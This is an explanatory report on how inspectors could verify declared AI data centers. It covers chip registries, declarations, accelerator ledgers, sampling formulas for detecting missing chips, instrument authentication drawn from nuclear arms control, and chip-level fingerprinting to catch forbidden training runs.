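# Routine On-Site Inspection of Declared AI Data Centers

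## What an inspection of a declared AI data center sets out to check

An AI data center is a building full of specialised chips that train and run AI systems. In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit the building and compare what they find with a declaration, the operator's written statement of the site's hardware, layout and uses. The operator is whoever runs the site, either a company or a state acting through one. Routine inspections take place because a site is on the inspectors' list, and they require no accusation or suspicion. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects declared nuclear plants on the same basis.

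A state that sells advanced chips abroad on conditions wants inspections to confirm that the buyer still has them. States that had agreed to limit some kind of AI development, such as training runs above a certain size, would want inspections for evidence that the others were keeping to the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, study such agreements, using the United States and China as their example. They think many of the ideal technical checks do not work yet, and that physical access to data centers can often substitute for them.

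### From chip to building

Inspectors count accelerators, or AI chips, which are built for the arithmetic of AI. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). An accelerator performs thousands of multiplications and additions at once and keeps fast memory right beside the processor. Visitors to a working hall don't see bare chips, because the chips are housed in larger equipment. In a common current design, which Nvidia sells as the NVL72, four accelerators sit in a tray, a flat metal drawer that also holds ordinary processors and network cards. Eighteen trays slide into a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person, so each rack holds 72 accelerators.

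The links between accelerators are called the interconnect. Inside a rack, short cables and dedicated switches let the 72 accelerators exchange data almost as if they were one large chip. Between racks, data travels more slowly, usually over optical fibre and through a hierarchy of network switches. Electricity arrives at a substation and passes through transformers to the racks, with batteries and generators in reserve. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which liquid or air carries from the racks to coolers outside.

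The accelerators in an AI data center do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. The accelerators run examples through the model, compute how each weight should change to reduce the error, apply the changes and repeat, often for weeks. When thousands of accelerators train one model together, they have to keep exchanging these corrections, so a large training run needs fast links across many racks. Inference uses a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. A small group of accelerators can hold a whole copy of the model, and for a text model, little besides text needs to pass in and out. The same accelerator can do either job, which causes much of the difficulty for inspectors.

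The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total is each chip's speed in FLOP per second, multiplied by the number of chips and the time they spend on the run. Lawmakers already use this measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developer, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari also points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

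### The example site

An invented site makes the quantities easier to hold in mind. It is large, and its racks are of the 72-accelerator kind.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,400 | assumption |
| Accelerators per rack | 72, in 18 trays of four | assumption |
| Trays | 25,200 | arithmetic |
| Accelerators | 100,800 | arithmetic |
| Power per rack | 0.14 MW | assumption |
| Power of all racks | about 196 MW | arithmetic |
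| Useful speed per accelerator | 10^15 FLOP per second | assumption |
| Useful speed of the site | about 10^20 FLOP per second | arithmetic |

The power and speed figures are assumed round numbers, not a manufacturer's specifications. At 0.14 MW per rack, each accelerator accounts for about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's other electronics.

US export law provides a rough check on the speed assumed in the example. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Dividing gives about 16,000 TPP per chip, or 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This is a theoretical peak for the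 H100, a 2022 chip. The example assumes that a newer, faster accelerator reaches the same speed in practice, once time spent waiting for data is included.

These assumptions imply that the whole site would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. A single rack would need more than four years, and 5,000 accelerators, about 5 percent of the site, would need 23 days. One rack would use 3,360 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, close to the roughly 3,600 that Ansari cites for training BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022.

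### Three claims in one declaration

Suppose the operator of the example site declares that the building holds 100,800 accelerators of a stated model, that the racks' wiring suits inference but not a large joint training run, and that the accelerators only answer customers' requests. An inspection can test three claims, each harder to check than the one before: that the declared chips are present, that the site can do no more than the operator declared, and that the chips do only what the operator declared.

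An inspection can check whether the declared chips are physically present. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech procedure for this. Countries report where their AI data centers are, identify and count the chips in them, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit to check whether a random sample of the expected chips is there. If visits are too infrequent to catch chips being removed between them, they would add security cameras and perimeter controls.

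Even a good count at the example site cannot show that the country has no second, undeclared site. Away from a known site, accelerators look much like other computers, and a secret data center may be easy to hide. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for hidden buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. The count at the example site would be one entry in that larger record.

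Capacity is what the equipment could do, whether or not it has ever done it. The number of accelerators sets an upper bound, and the interconnect determines how much of that capacity a single training run can use. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the corrections that training requires. To confirm such a limit, an inspector has to understand the wiring as well as count the chips, and has to consider that someone could add a cable after the visit.

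The computing power used for a large run may also extend beyond one building. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out such a run together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the same difficulty by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", facilities whose networks let them share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

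How the computers are used is the hardest thing to check, because computation leaves so little to see. A rack running a forbidden training job can look just like one answering users' questions. Power readings help, but Ansari notes that they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. The best evidence is in the operator's own records. A dishonest operator can falsify these, and even an honest one may not want to open them because they touch on customers' data and valuable models.

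Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the entries, and the two sides add up the confirmed uses to see whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. Over a year, the example site's accelerators could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 0.3 percent of the total. To rule out one such run by accounting alone, inspectors would have to confirm how the site used about 99.7 percent of its capacity. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would require them to confirm about 97 percent. Even at an honest site, idle or broken accelerators could leave a few percent of capacity unaccounted for, and inspectors would then have to verify that those accelerators were not in use.

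The claims also build on one another. If the total count is wrong, any calculation of the share accounted for by confirmed uses will be wrong too.

### Site visits that exist now

As of late November 2026, no treaty inspectorate for AI exists. The closest existing practice is the American end-use check, a visit to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used for the stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, so the total does not show how many involved AI servers.

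The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how the bureau checks buyers in China and Hong Kong. Specialists use shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to pick shipments that look risky. An export control officer visits the buyer, and the specialist then recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means that something indicates a violation. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or the goods could not be found. An AI inspectorate would also need an "unverified" rating, since otherwise it might record a refusal of access as compliance.

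The same audit also showed that BIS had lost track of some of its own checks, a problem separate from inspection technique. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS opened 642 post-shipment checks on about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, which works out to roughly seven per 100,000. The auditors found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of those, and BIS managers learned of it only from the audit. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. The case system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look through the files one at a time.

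The US government came close to proposing inspection visits for AI chips in particular. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a draft export rule with obligations that rose with the size of the order. For fewer than 1,000 chips, a buyer could get an exemption by letting the exporter monitor the chips and by running software that limits capacity by stopping them from joining into a cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from US export control officials. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* puts the possible inspections at 200,000 chips or more. The example site could therefore expect visits under the Reuters account but not under the Tom's Hardware one. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip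 exports* reports that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies, and that a US official called all the earlier discussions preliminary.

The November 2026 rule instead controls how chips are used. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data center that gives companies with headquarters or parent firms in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how the foreign data center checks its customers. Malaysia's trade minister also said in November that data centers there will have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such figures could be used in a declaration, but someone would still have to check them.

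The United States and China have discussed several AI measures, none of which involves visiting a data center. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments planned a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two sides to discuss comprehensive AI governance. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia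 de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

### How ready the methods are

Published assessments of readiness seem to conflict. Scher and Thiergart say that combining a registry with physical inspection is technically feasible today, and they rate the registry's feasibility as "high", with less than a year of development. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. He sorts mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term (engineering work but no fundamental research), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative.

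| Task | Claim it bears on | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | presence | high feasibility, under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Chips that report their own location securely | presence | at least two years away (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Cloud providers' usage and billing data | use | currently deployable (Ansari) |
| Power monitoring | capacity, use | deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work (Ansari) |
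| Software that classifies workloads | use | deployable where the operator cooperates; near-term against evasion (Ansari) |
| Meters inside the chip that count FLOP | use | requires R&D (Ansari) |

The two ratings conflict mostly because they cover different tasks. The optimistic rating is for listing chips and sending inspectors to look at them, while the pessimistic one is for devices that would prove what a chip has computed, above all meters inside the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years before enough chips carry them. Scher and Thiergart are hardly more optimistic about checking how chips are used. They say it is difficult to verify that known chips are not running a large training job, partly because re-running samples of the work requires a computing facility that both sides trust.

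How well an inspection method works depends as much on the assumed opponent as on the task. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool them, and Ansari finds no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. The low-tech count works better than the classifiers against such a state, but it faces a political obstacle because a government has to let foreign inspectors into the building.

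## Preparing the visit

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Without that record, they might still catch a crude violation, such as a building too small to hold the chips its owner bought, but they could not tell whether a thousand accelerators were missing.

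The two researchers propose that the company send these documents in advance: the export license, the buyer's statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a floor layout or rack map, and the shipping and receiving logs. They also want the name and credentials of everyone who will escort the inspectors, since an escort could lie about who they are. A 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro alleges that, as part of a conspiracy to smuggle chips to China, one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

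### What a declaration should contain

Those papers suit a check on whether chips are present. To test capacity and use as well, inspectors need a fuller declaration.

At the example site, the inventory would list the location of each of the 1,400 racks and the model and serial number of every accelerator in each rack. An inspector could then open any tray and know which four serial numbers to expect. If the inventory listed the chips without their locations, an operator could move the same chips from hall to hall ahead of the inspectors. The inventory should also cover servers without accelerators, because Scher and Thiergart note that mixing old and new chips, or AI and other chips, makes a data center harder to check.

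Three drawings go with the inventory. The floor plan shows every room, including offices and storerooms, with its dimensions. The electrical one-line diagram uses single lines to show how power flows from the substation through transformers and switches to the racks, and gives the rating of each part. The network diagram shows which machines the data cables connect and the speed of each link.

The operator would then name the tenants and the racks each one rents, state how much capacity goes to training, inference and other work, and list all changes since the last declaration. The list of changes is needed because even an honest inventory goes out of date. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, whose staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the example site would replace about 450 accelerators a year, and without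 a list of changes, each replacement would look like one missing chip and one undeclared chip.

American law briefly contained something close to such a declaration. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each export, provided they reported to the US government twice a year and accepted on-site reviews. BIS removed the program in its November 2026 rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

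Malaysia's planned disclosure law would cover data centers' GPU imports and power use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, operators would also have to identify themselves, their locations, and their hyperscale customers (the largest cloud companies). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) adds that operators will have to declare GPUs only if they are under US export controls, and that the government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027.

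| Part of the declaration | US program, 2024–2026 | Malaysia's plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by model, serial number and position | current inventory, with dates of receipt | number of export-controlled GPUs imported |
| Floor plan | security measures at each location | location of the site |
| Electrical diagram | none listed | electricity consumption |
| Network diagram | description of the network's architecture | none announced |
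| Tenants | current customers, with descriptions | operators and hyperscale customers |
| Categories of use | computing power needed for each use, and how the site uses it now | none announced |
| Changes | reports twice a year | continuing collection, interval not announced |

The largest gap in the Malaysian plan is that import figures don't show how many chips are still on site. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA. A site that imported 100,800 accelerators and shipped 10,000 of them onward would report the same import figure as a site that kept them all. Malaysia requires permits for US-made AI chips that enter or leave the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, but a smuggler is unlikely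 to apply for one. On 18 November Johari said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of re-exports that violated US rules, and that it would need the shipping manifests before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

The electricity figure doesn't show how many GPUs a site has. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's H100 at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000 watts, so 70 kilowatts could mean 100 H100s or 70 B200s, even before accounting for cooling, other equipment or idle time. GPUs outside US controls would add to the electricity figure but not to the GPU figure. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. The law might still expose a site that imports thousands of chips but uses hardly any power, which seems to be the case Malaysia has in mind.

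### Checking the building against its drawings

A declaration can omit a room even if everything it lists is correct. Nuclear inspectors check for such omissions through design information verification. The state gives the IAEA drawings of a plant, and inspectors compare them with the building, if possible during construction and again once the plant is running. They look for features such as an undeclared pipe that could carry nuclear material past the measuring points. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes verification of facility layouts as part of the IAEA's regular work at declared sites. Under the stricter agreements known as Additional Protocols, states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those adjacent to nuclear ones, and inspectors visit them.

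Inspectors would walk through the whole building with the floor plan, including the roof, the basement and the offices. They would measure the rooms from inside and compare the total with the building's outside measurements, because several missing metres could be a closed-off room. They would follow each power feed from the substation through its transformer and switches to equipment shown on the plan. They would trace the cooling pipes the same way, and ask about any pipe or cable that went through a wall into a neighbouring building.

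An inspector who traces the cooling pipes is more likely to find a large omission from the plan than a small one. Suppose the plan omits a room of 70 racks, with 5,040 accelerators drawing 9.8 MW. If the cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through, the room needs about 234 litres per second. At a typical speed of 2.5 metres per second, that flow requires supply and return pipes each about 35 centimetres wide (arithmetic), which would be hard to miss. A single hidden rack needs about 3 litres per second and a pipe 4 centimetres wide, which could pass for ordinary plumbing.

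How much one hidden rack matters depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and ban keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside monitored facilities. One rack from the example site could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 160 days, so inspectors would have to check the storerooms under that agreement. A single hidden rack would matter far less if the limit were 10^25 FLOP, because reaching it would take ten times as long.

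The best time for the full walk-through is before the racks arrive, while floors and ceilings are still open. On later visits, inspectors can concentrate on declared changes and a few places where the operator declared no changes.

### Instruments both sides can trust

Most of the tools are ordinary ones that electricians and network technicians already carry.

| Instrument | What the inspector does with it | What the host may fear |
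|---|---|---|
| Label scanner | reads serial numbers and compares them with the inventory | a hidden camera or radio |
| Clamp-on power meter | measures the current in a feed without cutting it | rapid readings that hint at what the chips are computing |
| Ultrasonic flow meter | measures coolant through the pipe wall | little beyond the site's total load |
| Thermal camera | finds running racks, and warm walls with nothing declared behind them | pictures of the layout and security equipment |
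| Cable tester | finds which two sockets a cable joins | a device plugged into the network that copies data or plants software |
| Offline computer | holds the declaration and the day's readings | copies of business records leaving the building |

The inspectors, in turn, fear that the host has altered the instrument. At the example site, a power meter that read 5 percent low would hide 9.8 MW, enough to run the 70-rack room. In arms control, "certification" is the process by which the host gains confidence in an instrument, and "authentication" is the process by which the inspector does. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that certification endangers authentication, because a host who is allowed to take a device apart to look for spying equipment also has a chance to tamper with it.

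Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could examine the equipment for eight hours and partly dismantle it with an inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled facility between uses. The inspectors mainly tested whether the equipment worked, by holding a calibration source near a neutron detector and seeing whether the count rose.

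A functional test can miss deliberate tampering. Vavrek and colleagues wrote malicious code that duplicated 10 percent of a radiation detector's readings, and only during the inspection, whose timing was known in advance. A weapon with a tenth of its radioactive material removed would still look complete. To detect such tampering, they run the device through a secret, random series of settings before the host receives it, repeat the series afterwards and compare the outputs. In trials with a gamma-ray detector, this method exposed both kinds of tampering they tried, though they still describe authentication as an open problem in arms control. The same test should work on a power meter, which is simpler.

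*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes another remedy, which uses duplicate instruments. The inspectors supply several copies, the host examines all but two as invasively as it likes, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Suppose there are ten copies and the host picks eight at random. If the host recognises any bug it sees, one bugged copy would escape detection one time in five, two would both escape one time in 45, and with three or more the host would be certain to find at least one. The inspectors can check for tampering too if they keep the last pair in sight and dismantle both at home. Spare power meters cost little, so this remedy suits data centers better than warhead laboratories.

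Under joint custody, the two sides store the tools between visits in a container that neither can open alone. This protection depends on the locks and seals, and Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most of these without detection. The inspectors should therefore test the tools again when they take them out.

When a measurement result is secret, an information barrier can reduce it to a yes or no. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a procedure in which two sides first measure an object they both accept as genuine, using a foil that encrypts the result. They then measure the object in question under the same conditions and use a statistical test agreed beforehand to decide whether it passes. In a data center, an offline computer could process confidential tenant records and show only whether the totals match the declaration.

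Barriers make authentication harder, though, because an inspector who sees only a green light can't ask about an odd dip in the full power reading. It seems wise to use barriers only for real secrets, such as customers' records, and to read serial numbers and pipe widths openly. Devices that intercept data between chips need far more vetting than any hand tool. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists suitable network taps and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that engineers still have to develop or identify.

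### What the host may keep covered

Managed access is the arms-control term for letting inspectors in while protecting secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state under a challenge inspection to shroud sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it covered is not part of a violation. A data center operator would want similar rights, though each has drawbacks.

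If the operator of the example site is allowed to shroud 1 percent of the racks, it can hide 1,008 accelerators from inspectors, which together could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 115 days (arithmetic). Inspectors can partly make up for this by measuring the power flowing into the covered racks, or by choosing one of them for the operator to uncover.

Escorts do little to limit an inspection as long as the inspectors choose the route. If the host chooses the route, the inspectors learn nothing about the rooms off it. As a compromise, the host can let them pick some of the rooms on the day of the visit. This helps less than it seems to, because inspectors who may enter only five of 20 rooms will miss a single suspicious room three times in four.

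An operator may also insist that inspectors read sensitive papers on site and take no copies. Inspectors then cannot compare the papers with those from another site to see whether the same serial numbers appear in both. Letting them leave with a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would partly fix this. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but inspectors can use it at the next visit to check whether the operator is presenting the same one. An operator worried about espionage would probably also resist Avellar and Grunewald's proposal that inspectors take timestamped, geotagged pictures of the equipment and upload them to a government database.

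### When the landlord does not run the computers

In a colocation center, a landlord provides the space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. The landlord can draw the floor plan and the electrical diagram but may be unable to describe any of the computing. An analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Straits Times said that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the capacity, and that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian data centers.

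Under the November 2026 US rule, if a data center will not or cannot provide information about its customers, the chip supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten advises data center owners to write audit rights into their contracts and to track how much computing power each group of customers receives.

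An inspectorate could divide the declaration between the landlord and the tenants. The landlord would declare the building, the power system and the racks that each tenant rents. Each tenant would declare its own chips, network and uses directly to the inspectors, so that the landlord and rival tenants would not see this information. A tenant that rents out its computing power to others would also have to name its customers. Leases would need a clause that lets inspectors into the tenants' locked cages, because a landlord without a key cannot let them in. If a tenant with 70 racks at the example site refused entry, the landlord could show the inspectors a meter reading of 9.8 MW but not the racks themselves. The inspectors would have to record 5,040 accelerators as unverified, enough for a large training run.

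## Counting the accelerators

At the example site, inspectors arrive with a list of 100,800 serial numbers. Reading them all would mean opening 25,200 trays, but inspectors can usually tell from a few hundred random checks whether a large number of accelerators are missing. Sampling works only if the list includes every accelerator the operator has received, so inspectors examine the accounting records first.

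### The ledger

In an accelerator ledger, as in any stock account, opening stock plus receipts, minus removals, failures and scrap, should equal closing stock. Nuclear inspectors apply the same rule to uranium and plutonium, but they have to weigh and analyse powders and liquids, and measurement error nearly always leaves a small imbalance. Accelerators can be counted individually, and each has its own serial number, so an honestly kept ledger should balance exactly, and inspectors can ask about a difference of even one accelerator.

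Suppose that the operator keeps 600 spares in a storeroom in addition to the 100,800 accelerators in the racks, and that 450 accelerators fail in a year, a rate close to the replacement rate at the American supercomputing center. The other entries below are also assumptions.

| Entry over one year | In the racks | In the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,800 | 600 |
| Received from the maker | 0 | +400 |
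| Failed and taken out of the racks | −450 | +450 |
| Spares fitted in their place | +450 | −450 |
| Returned to the maker | 0 | −380 |
| Scrapped | 0 | −40 |
| Closing stock | 100,800 | 580 |

The racks hold 100,800 accelerators at both the start and end of the year, although 820 accelerators have entered or left the building in between. An inspector who never visits the storeroom would miss all of these movements. The 580 accelerators in the storeroom at year's end should be 550 working spares and 30 dead units awaiting return or scrapping.

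A dishonest operator could easily remove accelerators by reporting them as failed. If the operator wrote off 1,008 working accelerators as scrap and sold them, the ledger would still balance. The recorded failure rate would jump from about 0.45 to 1.45 percent, which should prompt questions, but the same theft spread over five years would add only 0.2 points to each year's rate. A sensible rule would require the operator to keep every dead accelerator until an inspector has read its serial number and confirmed that it isn't a relabelled fake. If the operator returns a unit to its maker, the maker can confirm that it arrived.

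Repairs are harder to track because technicians may swap a whole tray of four accelerators when one fails, so four serial numbers leave the site and four others arrive. The maker may later send back the original tray, or repair it and sell it to someone else. A ledger that records only totals would balance in either case, so inspectors need the history of each serial number. An accelerator that the operator has reported as scrapped should never turn up in another data center.

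New accelerators can also spend months in boxes while builders finish a hall. The ledger should include them from the day they arrive, even if they are stored in a rented warehouse off site. Inspectors should open a random sample of the boxes, because a label doesn't prove what is inside. If the owner won't allow that, the contents count as unverified.

### Records that other people keep

Because the operator writes the ledger, inspectors have to compare it with records from people who would need to take part in any fraud. Makers' sales records are the natural place to start, although Nvidia's often don't identify the final buyer. Nvidia sells most data-center GPUs through distributors, server makers and other partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Inspectors would need those companies' records too, including the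 serial numbers in each delivery.

A serial number can help trace a rack to its manufacturer and customer, as a recent case shows. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack in Chinese loan papers. A company had pledged the rack, in a Shanghai data center, as collateral. Exporters need a US license to ship that model to China. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer. It later matched serial numbers to a shipment that went to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, but had not established how the equipment could have reached China. An inspectorate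 with access to every maker's sales records could run such a search in minutes.

Customs data provide a check on both makers and buyers, but the units vary. Trade records list one November 2025 shipment to a Malaysian data-center tenant as an Nvidia GPU baseboard, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. A baseboard is a circuit board that can carry eight GPUs, so a clerk who entered it as one item could undercount by seven. Other entries may give only a weight or a value. When goods are smuggled, customs data are also less reliable for exports than for imports, because the smuggler has an incentive to declare the goods as something else.

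Contracts are less useful than either, because an order may never turn into a delivery. Inspectors can use a contract to learn which suppliers to ask, but only deliveries belong in the receipts column.

### How many accelerators to check

Once the records are consistent, inspectors check them against the accelerators in the building. They number the entries in the ledger, draw some at random after the operator has committed to the list, and go to see whether each sampled accelerator is in its recorded location.

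Let N be the number of accelerators on the list, d the number missing and n the number that inspectors check. Any one missing accelerator escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If d are missing, the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors choose the largest chance of failure they will tolerate, β, set the two equal and solve for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because if one missing accelerator is left out of the sample, the next is slightly less likely to be left out. The formula is exact when only one accelerator is missing.

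Suppose that 1 percent of the example site's accelerators are missing, so d is 1,008, and that inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting the shortfall, so β is 0.05. The formula gives n = 100,800 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,008)), or about 300 checks. The size of the site hardly affects the result. A site ten times as large with 1 percent missing would also need about 300 checks, because each check would still have a 1 percent chance of finding an accelerator missing.

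How the inspectors spread the checks affects the result. Reading every accelerator in four racks would cover 288 of them with far less walking. But if the operator had sold 14 whole racks and replaced them with convincing dummies, four random racks would include a dummy only about 4 percent of the time. Checking one accelerator in each of many racks is much better. With 1,400 racks and 14 missing, the formula gives about 270 racks. Those checks would detect a scattered 1 percent shortfall about 93 percent of the time, so a plan of 300 checks in 300 different racks covers both possibilities.

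If only one of the 1,400 racks is missing, inspectors have to check 1,330 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. No sampling plan can reduce that number, because the chance of detecting a single missing rack equals the share of racks checked.

If an honest operator had not updated the list for a year, inspectors would still find one or two replaced accelerators in 300 checks. They would therefore trace each failed check through the repair records before calling it a discrepancy.

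Checking a sample of ledger entries cannot reveal accelerators that were never recorded. To look for those, inspectors pick random positions in the halls and storerooms, read the serial numbers they find there, and look for them in the ledger. This method cannot find accelerators in rooms the inspectors cannot enter.

### What counts as a significant quantity

The formula requires a value for d before anyone knows whether anything is missing. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. AI chips have no agreed equivalent, but negotiators could derive one from the limit they wanted to enforce. The table uses the example site's assumed speed and allows a year for the diverted accelerators to finish a forbidden training run.

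| Limit on a training run | Accelerators that reach it in a year | Random checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 32 | about 9,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 317 | about 950 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 3,170 | about 95 |

Reducing the limit by a factor of ten multiplies the work by nearly ten. At 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to check 9 percent of the site, and they might prefer to read every serial number instead of sampling.

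The two sides have to agree before the visit on how large a shortfall the inspection should be able to detect, because the same clean result can support very different conclusions. After 300 successful checks, an operator could say that the inspection had a 95 percent chance of exposing a 1 percent shortfall, a suspicious rival could say that it had only about a 19 percent chance of exposing the loss of 72 accelerators, enough to fill a rack, and both would be right.

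The threshold quantity should also apply to a whole country. Otherwise a state with ten such sites could take 100 accelerators from each and stay far below a threshold of 1,008 at every site. Inspectors can solve this with little effort by pooling the ten ledgers into a single list. About 3,000 checks spread at random over all ten sites would have a 95 percent chance of finding a total shortfall of 1,008, however the state had divided it.

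### Sampling chips to find a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed sampling chips for the more ambitious purpose of catching forbidden training runs. In his scheme, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments. An inspector who picked a chip would first match its serial number to the registry to confirm that the owner hadn't secretly resold it. The inspector would then read out the fingerprints and look for physical tampering. For each fingerprint, the owner would have to produce records of the training that led to it. The inspector could examine the chip on site or have it sent to a neutral place, which a security-conscious owner might prefer.

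A forbidden run may involve thousands of chips, but the inspector needs to find only one of them. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence, catching the run with probability p takes about ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) checks over the length of the run. Shavit works through a case that nearly matches the example site, with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. A year-long run of just under 10^25 FLOP would need 314 chips. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in a month, so q is about 0.3 percent. A 90 percent chance of detection then takes 771 checks a year, or about 63 a month.

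The operator gains little by changing the length of the run. Finishing in one month would take about 3,800 chips, and inspectors would have roughly the same 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them in that month's 63 checks. Spreading the work over a year would use fewer chips at a time, but inspectors would have 12 months to find one.

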